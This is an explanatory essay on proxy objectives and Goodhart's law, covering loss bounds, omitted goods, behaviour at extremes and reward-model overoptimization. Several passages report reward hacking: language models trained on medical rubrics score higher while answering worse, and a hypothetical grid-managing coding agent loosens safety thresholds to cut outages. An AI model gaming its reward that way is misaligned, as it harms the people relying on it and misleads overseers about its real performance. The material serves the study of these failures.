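A closely related inequality is standard in optimisation. *One-sided certification of surrogate near-minimizers* (Bounja, Achchab and Sakat, 2026) uses a version without constraints, in which the shortfall at any point is at most the square of the slope there divided by 2*m*. The proxy's slope is zero at an unconstrained peak of the proxy, so the true slope there is at most *e* and the shortfall is again at most *e*²/(2*m*).

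### Checking the inequality against the examples

In the linear version with swapped weights, *e* is about 0.028 and *d* about 141, so the loss is at most 4. The actual loss is 2, because 100 units of *y* are worth 51 and 100 units of *x* are worth 49. The limit is twice the actual loss because the proxy scores the wrong corner 2 higher than the right one. If the proxy's weights were 0.501 and 0.499, the agent would still choose the wrong corner and lose 2, but the limit would fall to 2.2.

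In the farming example, Farmer Jean's best plan makes $60. If Jean believes that the profit on a parsnip is $0.10 instead of $0.15, Jean grows only kale and makes $57.14, a loss of $2.86, or 4.8%. Only the parsnip profit is wrong, by $0.05 each, and the number of parsnips falls from 80 to zero, so the loss cannot exceed $4. The plan changes a lot, but the loss is modest because it stays in proportion to the error.

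The loss can equal the limit exactly when a linear objective has a quadratic penalty for moving away from a 50/50 split. With a penalty strength of 0.001, swapping the weights moves the split from 40/60 to 60/40. The penalised objective falls from its maximum of 50.1 to 49.7, a loss of 0.4. The limit, *e*²/(2*m*), is 0.0008/0.002, which is also 0.4.

In the square-root version, *e* is about 0.0020 at the split the proxy leads to. If both amounts are known to lie between 40 and 60, *m* is about 0.00026 and the loss is at most 0.0076. The actual loss is 0.0057.

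The agent again swaps the true weights, and the next table shows how its loss changes as those weights get closer together. Losses are percentages of the best attainable value.

| True weights (*x*, *y*) | Error on each weight | Loss, linear version | Loss, square-root version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02 | 3.9% | 0.08% |
| 0.499, 0.501 | 0.002 | 0.4% | 0.0008% |

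In the linear version, cutting the error to a tenth cuts the loss to about a tenth, even though the agent moves all 100 units in every row. In the square-root version, the same change cuts the loss to about a hundredth.

As curvature weakens, the loss rises towards the 3.9% of the linear case. If value is *px*ʳ + *qy*ʳ, with weights of 0.49 and 0.51, swapping the weights loses 0.08% of the value when *r* is 0.5, 0.7% when *r* is 0.9 and 3.8% when *r* is 0.99.

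### What counts as a small error

The error *e* is an error in marginal values, and a proxy can match the true value of the chosen option while being badly wrong about marginal values. Bounja and colleagues prove this with an example in which the agent picks a number *x* between 0 and 1 to minimize a cost. For any number *M* of at least 1, the true cost is (*M* − 1)*x* + *x*², and the proxy cost is *M* + (*x* − 1)². Both functions have curvature 2.

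The true cost has its minimum, zero, at *x* = 0, while the proxy cost has its minimum at *x* = 1. Both functions equal *M* at *x* = 1, so a check of the chosen point would find no error in the proxy, even though the agent has lost *M*, which can be arbitrarily large. The error is visible in the marginal values, since at *x* = 1 the true cost rises at a rate of *M* + 1 per unit while the proxy is flat. With *e* = *M* + 1, *d* = 1 and *m* = 2, the inequality limits the loss to at most *M*, which is the actual loss.

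A check on values can work if it covers more than the chosen point. Suppose the proxy differs from the true objective by at most *δ* at every feasible choice. At worst, the proxy is *δ* too low at the best choice and *δ* too high at the chosen one, so the loss is at most 2*δ*. This limit doesn't require curvature or mixtures, so it also applies to indivisible goods. In the example with blocks of 60 units, swapping the weights makes the agent buy a block worth 3.80 instead of one worth 3.95. The proxy is wrong by about 0.155 for each block, so the limit is 0.31 and the actual loss is half that. The loss is 3.9% of the best attainable value, as in the linear version, because an agent that must choose between whole blocks cannot make a small adjustment.

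Multiplying every marginal value in the proxy by 10 does not change the agent's choice, but it can make *e* much larger, so one should rescale the proxy to match the true marginal values as closely as possible before calculating *e*. If *e* is still large after the best rescaling, the proxy is wrong about the goods' relative marginal values, at least at the choice it leads to.

### Losses averaged over many decisions

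The formula *e*²/(2*m*) limits the loss from one decision. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) gives a matching result for the average loss when an agent must choose before it knows the exact marginal values and so acts on their mean. If the objective is quadratic and the choice is unconstrained, the expected loss equals the variance of the marginal values divided by twice the curvature, so no other feature of their distribution matters. With several goods, the formula adds up the contributions from different directions.

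For example, suppose an agent's estimate of a marginal value is always off by 1, with too high and too low equally likely. A second agent's estimate is right 99 times out of 100 and otherwise off by 10, again with either direction equally likely. The variance is 1 in both cases, so the two agents have the same average loss. But the second agent loses value in only one decision out of 100, and that loss is 100 times as large as the first agent's loss in each decision.

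Linear objectives can also have a second-order average loss if the agent faces many different decisions. Halving the error halves both the chance of choosing the wrong vertex and the typical loss from doing so, because the agent then makes that mistake only when the vertices are even closer in value. The average loss therefore falls to about a quarter.

Suppose an agent repeatedly divides 100 units between two goods, and the true difference between their weights is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. If the proxy always overstates the difference by 0.02, the agent chooses the wrong corner in 1% of cases and loses 1 on average in those cases, so the overall average loss is 0.01. With an error of 0.01, the agent chooses the wrong corner in 0.5% of cases and loses 0.5 on average in those cases, so the overall average loss is 0.0025.

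Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove the general result for linear objectives on flat-sided sets, assuming that the true weights have a smooth distribution. They tested it on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube by drawing weights at random, adding errors of a controlled size and solving each problem again. For small errors, the average loss should be proportional to the square of the error. Their estimates of the exponent ranged from 1.980 to 2.016, and the pattern weakened as the errors grew.

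This averaging does not help an agent that faces the same near-tie every time. If the weights are always 0.49 and 0.51 and the agent always swaps them, it loses 3.9% on every decision. It also does not help with a single irreversible decision, where the upper bound on the loss is still proportional to the error.

### Getting the weights wrong and getting the shape wrong

So far, the true objective and the proxy have mostly had the same shape. They can also differ. With true weights of 0.49 and 0.51 and a proxy that swaps them, there are four combinations, with these losses as percentages of the best attainable value:

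| | Linear proxy (choice 100/0) | Square-root proxy (choice 52/48) |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear true objective** | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| **Square-root true objective** | 31% | 0.08% |

If the true objective is linear, the best choice is worth 51. Spending everything on *x* gives 49, and a 52/48 split gives 0.49 × 52 + 0.51 × 48 = 49.96. If the true objective uses square roots, the best choice is worth 7.072, the same 52/48 split gives 7.067, and spending everything on *x* gives 0.49 × √100 = 4.9.

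These percentages assume that having none of either good is worth zero. Adding a constant to the objective would change the percentages without changing any choice. A loss can be clearer when expressed as the amount of the resource that an agent with the correct objective could give up and still do as well as an agent with the proxy. When the true objective is linear, this amount is 3.9 units out of 100 for the linear proxy and 2.0 for the square-root proxy. When the true objective is the square-root one, it is 52 units for the linear proxy and 0.16 for the square-root proxy.

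Most of the 31% loss comes from assuming that the hundredth unit of a good is worth as much as the first, not from swapping the weights. An agent with a linear proxy and the correct weights would put everything into *y*, for a value of 5.1, and would still lose 28%.

In terms of the inequality, the wrong shape is a large error in marginal values. A linear proxy that is exactly right at a 50/50 split keeps the marginal value of *y* at about 0.036 throughout. But the true marginal value rises to about 0.26 when only one unit of *y* is left, and to about 2.6 when only a hundredth of a unit is left. At zero *y*, the true marginal value is infinite, so no finite *e* is large enough and the inequality gives no limit at all. (The later section on extremes deals with proxies that go wrong only in unusual conditions.)

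The loss in this case is still finite because the square root of zero is zero. If value depends on logarithms, with a true objective of 0.49 ln *x* + 0.51 ln *y*, the loss has no upper limit. The best split is 49/51. If the agent leaves just one unit for *y*, it loses about 1.7, and each further tenfold cut in *y* adds about 1.2 to the loss. At zero *y*, the value is minus infinity. An agent that keeps the logarithmic objective but swaps the weights loses only 0.0008, equivalent to wasting 0.08% of the budget.

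The agent's distance from the best choice is a poor guide to how much value it loses. The agent ends up 100 units away and loses 3.9% of the value when both functions are linear, but it loses 31% at only 52 units away when just the proxy is linear.

With two goods, an agent that knows the correct weights can lose more value by overlooking diminishing returns than by assuming them where there are none. If the true objective is linear and the proxy uses square roots, the agent loses at most about 11% of the attainable value. If the true objective uses square roots and the proxy is linear, the loss can reach 29%.

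When there are many goods, either mistake can lose most of the attainable value, so this comparison does not show which is worse. Suppose there are 100 goods with equal weights and the true objective uses square roots. Spending everything on one good loses 90% of the attainable value. Now suppose the true objective is linear, one good has a weight of 1 and the other 99 have a weight of 0.3. An agent with a square-root proxy and the correct weights spends only about 10% of its budget on the best good and loses 63%. It is therefore worth finding out how quickly marginal values fall before relying on either proxy.

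### Small private losses and large social ones

A mistake can cause a second-order loss for the person who makes it and a first-order loss for everyone else. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made this argument in 1985 to explain how small departures from perfect rationality could contribute to recessions. In their model, some firms leave their prices and wages unchanged when demand shifts. Each loses very little by doing so, but together they cause much larger changes in output and employment. Economists call such behaviour near-rational because the person or firm has so little to gain by correcting it.

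Suppose a firm has a cost of 20 per unit and sells 100 − *P* units at a price of *P*. Its most profitable price is 60, at which it sells 40 units. Demand then weakens slightly, so the firm sells 98 − *P* units. The most profitable price is now 59, at which it sells 39 units and makes a profit of 1,521. If the firm leaves its price at 60, it sells 38 units and makes 1,520. The mistake costs the firm 1, or less than 0.1% of its profit.

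Its customers lose far more because the firm did not cut its price. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay, is 722 at the higher price and would have been 760.5 at the lower one, a loss of 38.5.

If demand weakens by half as much, the firm's loss falls from 1 to 0.25, while the customers' loss falls from 38.5 to about 19.6. The firm's loss is second-order because its price is close to the one that maximises its profit. The customers' loss is first-order because any price cut would increase their surplus.

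Akerlof and Yellen's model included firms with some power over prices and firms that paid high wages to make their workers more productive. The two economists conjectured that neither feature was essential. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* confirms this in a model with competitive markets for both labour and goods, where policies that cost firms only a second-order amount of profit still produce first-order changes in output and employment.

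In *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment* (2017), Hassan and Mertens find a similar gap in a model of the stock market. Each household has some private information about how productive the economy will be, and share prices combine this information. Households also make small errors that tend to go in the same direction. When they are slightly too optimistic, they buy more shares and the price rises. Other households can't tell whether the rise reflects good news or others' mistakes, so they become more optimistic and push the price up further.

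Share prices therefore carry less information about the economy, and shares become riskier. Investors demand a higher return for the extra risk, which distorts how much capital the economy accumulates and how much people can consume in the long run. A household that corrected only its own errors would gain very little, because share prices would be no more informative than before.

The 2014 revision of Hassan and Mertens's 2011 working paper estimated the private and social costs of the errors. Avoiding them would be worth about 0.01% of lifetime consumption to an individual household. The cost to society ranged from 3.59% to 69.71%, depending on the version of the model. That range is too wide to support any particular estimate of the social cost, but even the lowest figure is more than 350 times the private cost.

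In the two-good example, too, a small loss in total value can accompany a much larger loss for one person. Swapping the weights in the square-root version reduces total value by only 0.08%. But if one person receives all of the *x* and another all of the *y*, the second person's share falls from 52 units to 48, a drop of nearly 8%. That drop is larger because the original allocation maximized the combined objective, not that person's share.

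A loss is therefore second-order only relative to a particular objective, and only if the agent was close to an interior optimum of that objective. For any other objective, the loss or gain from a small move is usually proportional to the distance moved. The proxy itself is the most misleading objective to use for this check, because the agent's choice always maximizes it, so the measured loss is zero however large the true loss is.

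## Checking for goods the objective leaves out

Diminishing returns keep the loss small when the weights are slightly wrong, but they don't protect a good that the proxy leaves out. That good has zero marginal value in the proxy, so the agent has no reason to buy any of it.

The agent will also give up any of the missing good it already has if this frees resources for the listed goods, so the missing good falls to the lowest amount the constraints allow. This happens unless the proxy stops rising altogether once the agent has enough of the listed goods, because the agent then has no use for extra resources.

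### Three goods, one of them missing

Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide among *x*, *y* and *z*, which have equal weights and cost 1 per unit. The proxy has diminishing returns on *x* and *y* but leaves out *z*, so the agent chooses 50/50/0. The loss depends on the true objective:

| True objective | Highest possible value | Value of 50/50/0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 100 | 100 | none |
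| √*x* + √*y* + √*z* | 17.32 | 14.14 | 18% |
| ln *x* + ln *y* + ln *z* | 10.52 | minus infinity | unlimited |

In the linear case, *x* and *y* are perfect substitutes for *z*, so omitting *z* loses no utility. In the square-root case, the best split is 33.3 units of each good, and omitting *z* loses as much utility as wasting a third of the budget. In the logarithmic case, leaving even one unit for *z* would limit the loss to 2.7, equivalent to wasting about 60% of the budget.

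More generally, suppose there are *L* equally weighted goods, the true value of each is its amount raised to the power *r*, and the proxy lists only *J* of them. The agent gets a fraction (*J*/*L*)^(1 − *r*) of the best attainable value. With two goods out of three, it loses 4% when *r* is 0.9, 18% when *r* is 0.5 and 31% when *r* is 0.1. More curvature in the true objective (a lower *r*) therefore increases the loss from leaving out goods, whereas it greatly reduced the loss from swapping two similar weights.

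This pattern depends on the missing good being no more valuable than the others. If *z* has a weight of 10 and the other two goods have weights of 1, leaving out *z* loses 90% of the maximum utility in the linear case and 86% in the square-root case.

### A general model of omission

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the same problem without assuming a particular objective. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and true utility rises with each of them. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than *L* attributes and rises with each one it includes. A resource constraint limits which states are feasible, and more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot moves through feasible states to bring the proxy as close to its maximum as it can.

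Their first theorem is that if the state of the world settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the world settles at a state where an omitted attribute *k* is above its floor.
2. Lowering *k* slightly frees some resources.
3. The robot can use these resources to raise a listed attribute *j* slightly and still satisfy the constraint.
4. The proxy ignores *k* and rises with *j*, so the new state has a higher proxy value. The robot had therefore not maximised the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that it had.

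The proof works for any continuous proxy that rises with every listed attribute, whether it is linear or strongly concave. It doesn't show that the person is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may even be optimal, as it is in the linear three-good case.

### When the loss has no limit

Their second theorem gives the condition for an arbitrarily large loss. For every level of true utility, however low, the set of states that reach at least that level and satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the floors, must be compact. This means roughly that no attribute can rise or fall forever without breaking the constraint or pushing utility below that level.

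If this condition holds for every level, any incomplete proxy can lead to unlimited damage. For any level of utility, the robot eventually pushes true utility down to that level or lower if the floor under one omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee doesn't hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

The linear three-good objective fails the condition. If quantities could go below zero, the agent could keep moving units from *z* to *x* forever without changing total value or resource use.

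Falling marginal utility and rising opportunity cost both help to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine them in a ratio called sensitivity, an attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal resource cost, which is also the ratio used in the test for a corner. Suppose the robot takes resources from an omitted attribute to raise a listed one. This may raise true utility at first, if the listed attribute has the higher sensitivity. As the listed attribute grows, its sensitivity falls because each extra unit adds less utility or takes more resources. Eventually the trade reduces true utility, but the robot continues because it still raises the proxy.

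### A recommendation system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The system starts with high diversity and well-being. As it optimises the proxy, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

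Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two attributes at 6.4 each, so that true utility is 18.8. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement brings all four attributes to 5, where true utility reaches its maximum of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the system keeps shifting resources until it has about 7.07 of each and none of the other two attributes. True utility falls to 14.1, while the proxy has risen from 6 to 14.1.

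True utility in the final state is 29% below its maximum, even though it is linear, because the constraint is curved and each further unit of one attribute requires giving up more of the others. With a linear true objective, omitting a good is therefore harmless only if the trade-off between the goods is also linear and giving up listed goods for the missing one would not raise utility.

However, the example cannot illustrate an unlimited loss. Because the constraint squares each attribute, moving an attribute below zero uses up resources, just as raising it above zero does. The system therefore has no reason to push well-being below zero.

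### When doing nothing would have been better

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it implies harm only if the floors are low enough. The condition holds in one of Neth's examples, where true utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, the constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and neither good can fall below zero. Maximising the proxy gives a true utility of about 4.25, which is a gain for an agent that starts with 2 of each good (true utility 4) but a loss for one that starts with 3 of each (true utility 6).

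The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. An agent can still do serious harm under such a function, as in the square-root case above.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has more than the minimum of at least one omitted good. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted good starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

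In the square-root version of the three-good example, Minimal Balance holds because the best split includes 33.3 units of *z*. An agent can get a utility of at most 14.14 without any *z*. A starting split of 80/10/10 gives 15.27, so Actual Balance holds and maximising the proxy does harm. A split of 90/5/5 gives only 13.96, so an agent that starts there gains from maximising the incomplete proxy.

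Neth also compares the loss with the cost of finding and using the true objective. In the square-root case, it would be worth spending up to a third of the budget on measuring *z* and adding it to the proxy.

These results describe where the optimisation ends, not how quickly true utility falls. An agent that stops early may raise true utility without ever lowering it.

### Why listing every good may not be enough

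A proxy can include every good but weight one so lightly that the agent buys almost none of it. If the proxy is √*x* + √*y* + 0.01√*z*, the agent buys about 0.005 units of *z*. It loses 17.9% under the square-root true objective, compared with 18.4% if the proxy omits *z*.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a result about proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade them off differently. The result assumes that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. If the true value is very low in some state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, then some proxy of this kind leads a powerful enough optimiser to a value at least as low. In their example, a restaurant's AI agent has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the plan that scores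 best on it sacrifices satisfaction completely. The theorem allows any increasing trade-off, however wrong, and it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce a harmful proxy.

Designers who add missing goods one at a time may still leave some out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that manages an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which risks a catastrophic blackout. Designers could correct this mistake once they knew about it, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

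Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective that scores only outcomes needs a prohibitive amount of information to be safe for a very capable agent. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, and an extension relaxes this only for groups of outcomes with identical values. Human values are far more regular than either version assumes, so the theorem is better evidence that a list of goods can be incomplete than it is of how long a safe list would have to be.

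### Omitted qualities in language-model training

Developers often train language models with rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. Another model checks each answer against the list, and the score becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical questions, then asked three frontier models to compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

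On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. The qualities that declined match the rubric's gaps, which fits the omission model well, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

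*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline and tests whether combining the criteria differently prevents it. Ordinary training on medical rubrics raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then grouped the rubric criteria and gave an answer credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, so easy points could no longer make up for missing an essential criterion in the same group. With this change, the score on the physicians' criteria ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0.

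The way a proxy combines its criteria matters, but it cannot fully make up for missing ones. The researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Adding a needless high-risk test changed the ordinary reward by 0.3 points, less than a harmless paraphrase did, because no criterion ruled it out. When the criteria were grouped, adding such a test lowered the reward by only 1.4 points. The penalty rose to 5.8 points when the researchers also rewrote each group and added a clause naming conditions that would void the group's credit.

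Rewards learned from data can also leave out goods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares the failure of a learned reward under heavy optimisation to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting, because the learned reward may not depend on some features that matter.

### Two remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose limiting the robot's impact. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy correctly measures the value of the listed attributes at those amounts, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Under the square-root objective, a robot that starts at 20/50/30 and must leave *z* unchanged moves to 35/35/30, which raises true value from 17.02 to 17.31. But a robot that starts with one unit of *z* has to stay there, so it cannot correct the shortage. The robot also has to avoid affecting a large set of attributes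 that its designers may not have identified.

Their other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, a person looks at the current state and chooses a proxy containing the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot lowers omitted attributes only when doing so helps the listed ones, and if it moves slowly enough for the person to react. The robot must also let the person change its objective or switch it off. Without the first condition, the robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once.

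Combining the two remedies can lead all the way to the best state. Each new proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. In the square-root example, starting from 60/30/10, the first proxy could cover *x* and *z* and lead to 35/30/35. The next could cover *x* and *y* and lead to 32.5/32.5/35, which is already within 0.02% of the maximum value, even though neither proxy lists all three goods.

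Neth objects that choosing these proxies requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, but people usually use proxies because they can't do this. A less demanding approach is to stop whenever true utility seems to be falling and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to tell if the damage appears late.

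### Signs that something is missing

One can test a proxy before anyone optimises it, as the researchers did with the medical answers, by worsening one thing that matters while holding everything else fixed and checking whether the score falls. If the score hardly moves, the proxy does little or nothing to protect that good.

Once optimisation has begun, a typical warning sign is that an unmeasured quantity falls steadily while the proxy rises. The problem may not show up in overall results until much later. The next table shows what happens under the square-root objective if an agent starts from the best split and gradually moves resources from *z* to the other two goods.

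| Units of *z* left | Proxy | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 11.55 | 17.32 | 0% |
| 20 | 12.65 | 17.12 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 13.42 | 16.58 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 13.78 | 16.02 | 7.5% |
| 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 18.4% |

The agent has used up 40% of *z* by the time true value has dropped by about 1%. Nearly 60% of the total loss comes from the last five units. It is therefore safer to track the quantities the agent could sacrifice, such as staff time, maintenance or the accuracy of answers, than to wait for a clear fall in overall results.

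Some checks have to be independent of the proxy, like the judges' comparisons without the rubric. Neth points out that a quantity may also fall for reasons unrelated to the optimisation. If the damage is reversible, pausing the optimisation and seeing whether the quantity recovers can help show whether the optimisation caused the fall.

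## Checking whether the objective still holds at the extremes

A proxy can list every good and weight each one almost correctly but still fail because it is accurate only in the conditions where people checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In the first, the proxy is too simple, like the straight line fitted to a short stretch of the square-root curve. In the second, the proxy is exactly right in the observed region, but the relationship changes outside it. For example, wind speed varies with height differently above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so even perfect measurements from below that layer would mislead someone predicting winds above it.

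### Noise and extremes

Regressional Goodhart is a different and usually milder problem. If a score is the sum of an option's true quality and random noise, the options with the highest scores tend to have both high quality and positive noise. Suppose quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same spread. Options that score 4 then have an average quality of 2, and options that score 8 have an average quality of 4.

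The score overstates quality, but options with higher scores are still better on average. Anyone who knows about the noise can halve every score and get a fair estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this overstatement as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

At the extremes, a higher score may not improve quality and may even reduce it. Halving the scores doesn't correct for this, because the relationship between score and quality there differs from the one people observed.

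### What ordinary data leave unchecked

The bound on the loss from a small error, *e*²/(2*m*), depends on the error in marginal values at the choice that the proxy leads to. Data from ordinary conditions show this error only at ordinary choices. If nobody has put more than 60 units into a good, the data are the same whether the good keeps its value beyond 60 units or becomes worthless at 70.

Huang, Block and colleagues make this precise for language models in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a learned scoring function called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Huang and colleagues write *ε*² for the reward model's average squared error over the answers the language model ordinarily writes. They also use a coverage figure, *C*, which is large when good answers are rare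 among them. If there is a single target answer, *C* is 1 divided by the probability that the language model writes it.

They prove that no method of selecting answers can guarantee a loss below ¼√(*Cε*²) in every case with that error and coverage. If the target answer appears once in 10,000 samples and the average squared error is 0.0001, which means a typical error of 0.01 on ordinary answers, the loss can be at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

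This is possible because a rare mistake barely affects an average. Suppose the reward model is perfect except that it overrates one bad answer by one point, and this answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any sample. The mistake adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error. The bad answer turns up about 1% of the time with 100 samples, 63% of the time with 10,000, and almost always with 100,000. If no other answer scores as high, the user gets the bad one.

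In experiments on school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples increased, while the selected answers still scored highly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case where a reward predicts people's approval well in the training data, yet optimising it lowers the actual rate of approval.

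### One bad use among a hundred

Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide among 100 uses. The proxy correctly gives 99 of the uses a weight of 1 each. It gives the last use a weight of 1.02, but that use is worth nothing.

An agent with a linear proxy spends the whole budget on the worthless use and gets no value from it. With a logarithmic proxy, the agent divides the budget in proportion to the weights, so the worthless use gets 1.02/100.02, or about 1%. It splits the rest evenly among the other 99 uses, so the mistake has the same effect as losing about 1% of the budget.

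The correct weight is zero, so the weight of 1.02 is wrong by as much as the value of anything else the agent could buy. The error looks small because 1.02 is only 2% higher than the other weights. Someone who checked the linear proxy against an even split would hardly notice the error, because the proxy would give a total of 100.02 when the true total was 99.

Now suppose the proxy gives the last use a weight of 1,000, perhaps because someone confused grams with kilograms. Under the logarithmic proxy, the agent then spends 1,000/1,099, or 91%, of its budget on the worthless use. The next table shows the share of the budget the agent wastes under four proxies. The reciprocal proxy subtracts each use's weight divided by its amount, so its returns diminish faster than the logarithm's.

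| Weight on the worthless use | Linear | Square-root | Logarithmic | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 9% | 3% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 91% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

Curvature limits the damage from moderate errors, and more curvature lets the agent withstand larger ones, but for each of these proxies a large enough error still wastes almost everything. To judge whether a given amount of curvature is enough, we need some idea of how large the worst error could be.

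A small change to the example turns it into a case of extremal Goodhart. Suppose the first unit spent on the last use really is worth 1.02, but further units are worth nothing. If people have always spent one unit on each use, the linear proxy matches everything they have seen. The best attainable value is 100.02. An agent with the linear proxy puts all 100 units into the last use and gets 1.02, a loss of 99%. An agent with the logarithmic proxy puts 1.02 units there and wastes only 0.02 of a unit. Curvature helps because it keeps the agent close to the amounts that people have checked.

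### Why the largest errors matter most

An agent that searches through more options is likely to find one with a larger error. How much larger depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability falls as errors get bigger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, very large errors are extremely rare, so the largest of a million normal errors is typically only about twice the largest of a hundred. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are much more common. If the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size, the largest of a million errors is typically about 100 times the largest of a hundred.

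*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the sum of the true goal and an error, which is independent of the goal in most of the paper's results. An optimiser keeps only the options with the highest measures, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how the goal behaves among these options as the selection gets stricter.

Suppose the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 before any selection. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the measure remains useful until the optimiser selects roughly the top one in 50 billion. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, selecting less than about the top 14% can be counterproductive. Testing the correlation under ordinary conditions would not distinguish the two cases.

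A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high threshold. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error an option needs, the further its error is likely to exceed that size. Among the options that pass, the poor ones therefore tend to score higher on the measure than the good ones. With such errors, tightening selection first raises the average goal value and then brings it back to where it was before any selection.

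Heavy-tailed errors do not always have this effect. If the goal also follows a power law, and its tail is heavier than the error's, most of the options with the highest measures are truly excellent, and the correlation approaches 1 as selection tightens.

The worst result arises when the goal and error are not independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which stricter selection makes the selected options' average goal value fall without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. The error's tail is heaviest for the worst options, so these eventually dominate the selection.

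They also simulate a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes. The measure underestimates how strongly past recommendations influence what a user wants next. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. This is a toy model, but it shows how a system's effects on its surroundings can create a large error that was absent from a fixed test.

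Taking the logarithm of the measure makes no difference in any of these models, just as taking the logarithm of a total made none in the two-good example. Curvature helped in the example with 100 uses because the agent could spread its budget across them, but an agent that must choose one plan, one model or one answer cannot do this.

### When the error depends on the goal

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about selecting options above a threshold when the error is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value of the selected options returns to its level before selection as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

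Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models by scoring large samples of text with them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. If that were the only factor, stronger optimisation should keep helping. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had earlier reported experiments in which true performance eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors in reward models are not independent of quality.

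One of their examples shows how much independence matters. The goal follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Options whose goal lies between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of the goal. But almost every option that clears a very high threshold comes from the range between −1 and 1, so the average goal can't rise above 1 however strict the selection becomes. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. It is actually 1, because a higher goal within that range still makes it easier to clear the threshold.)

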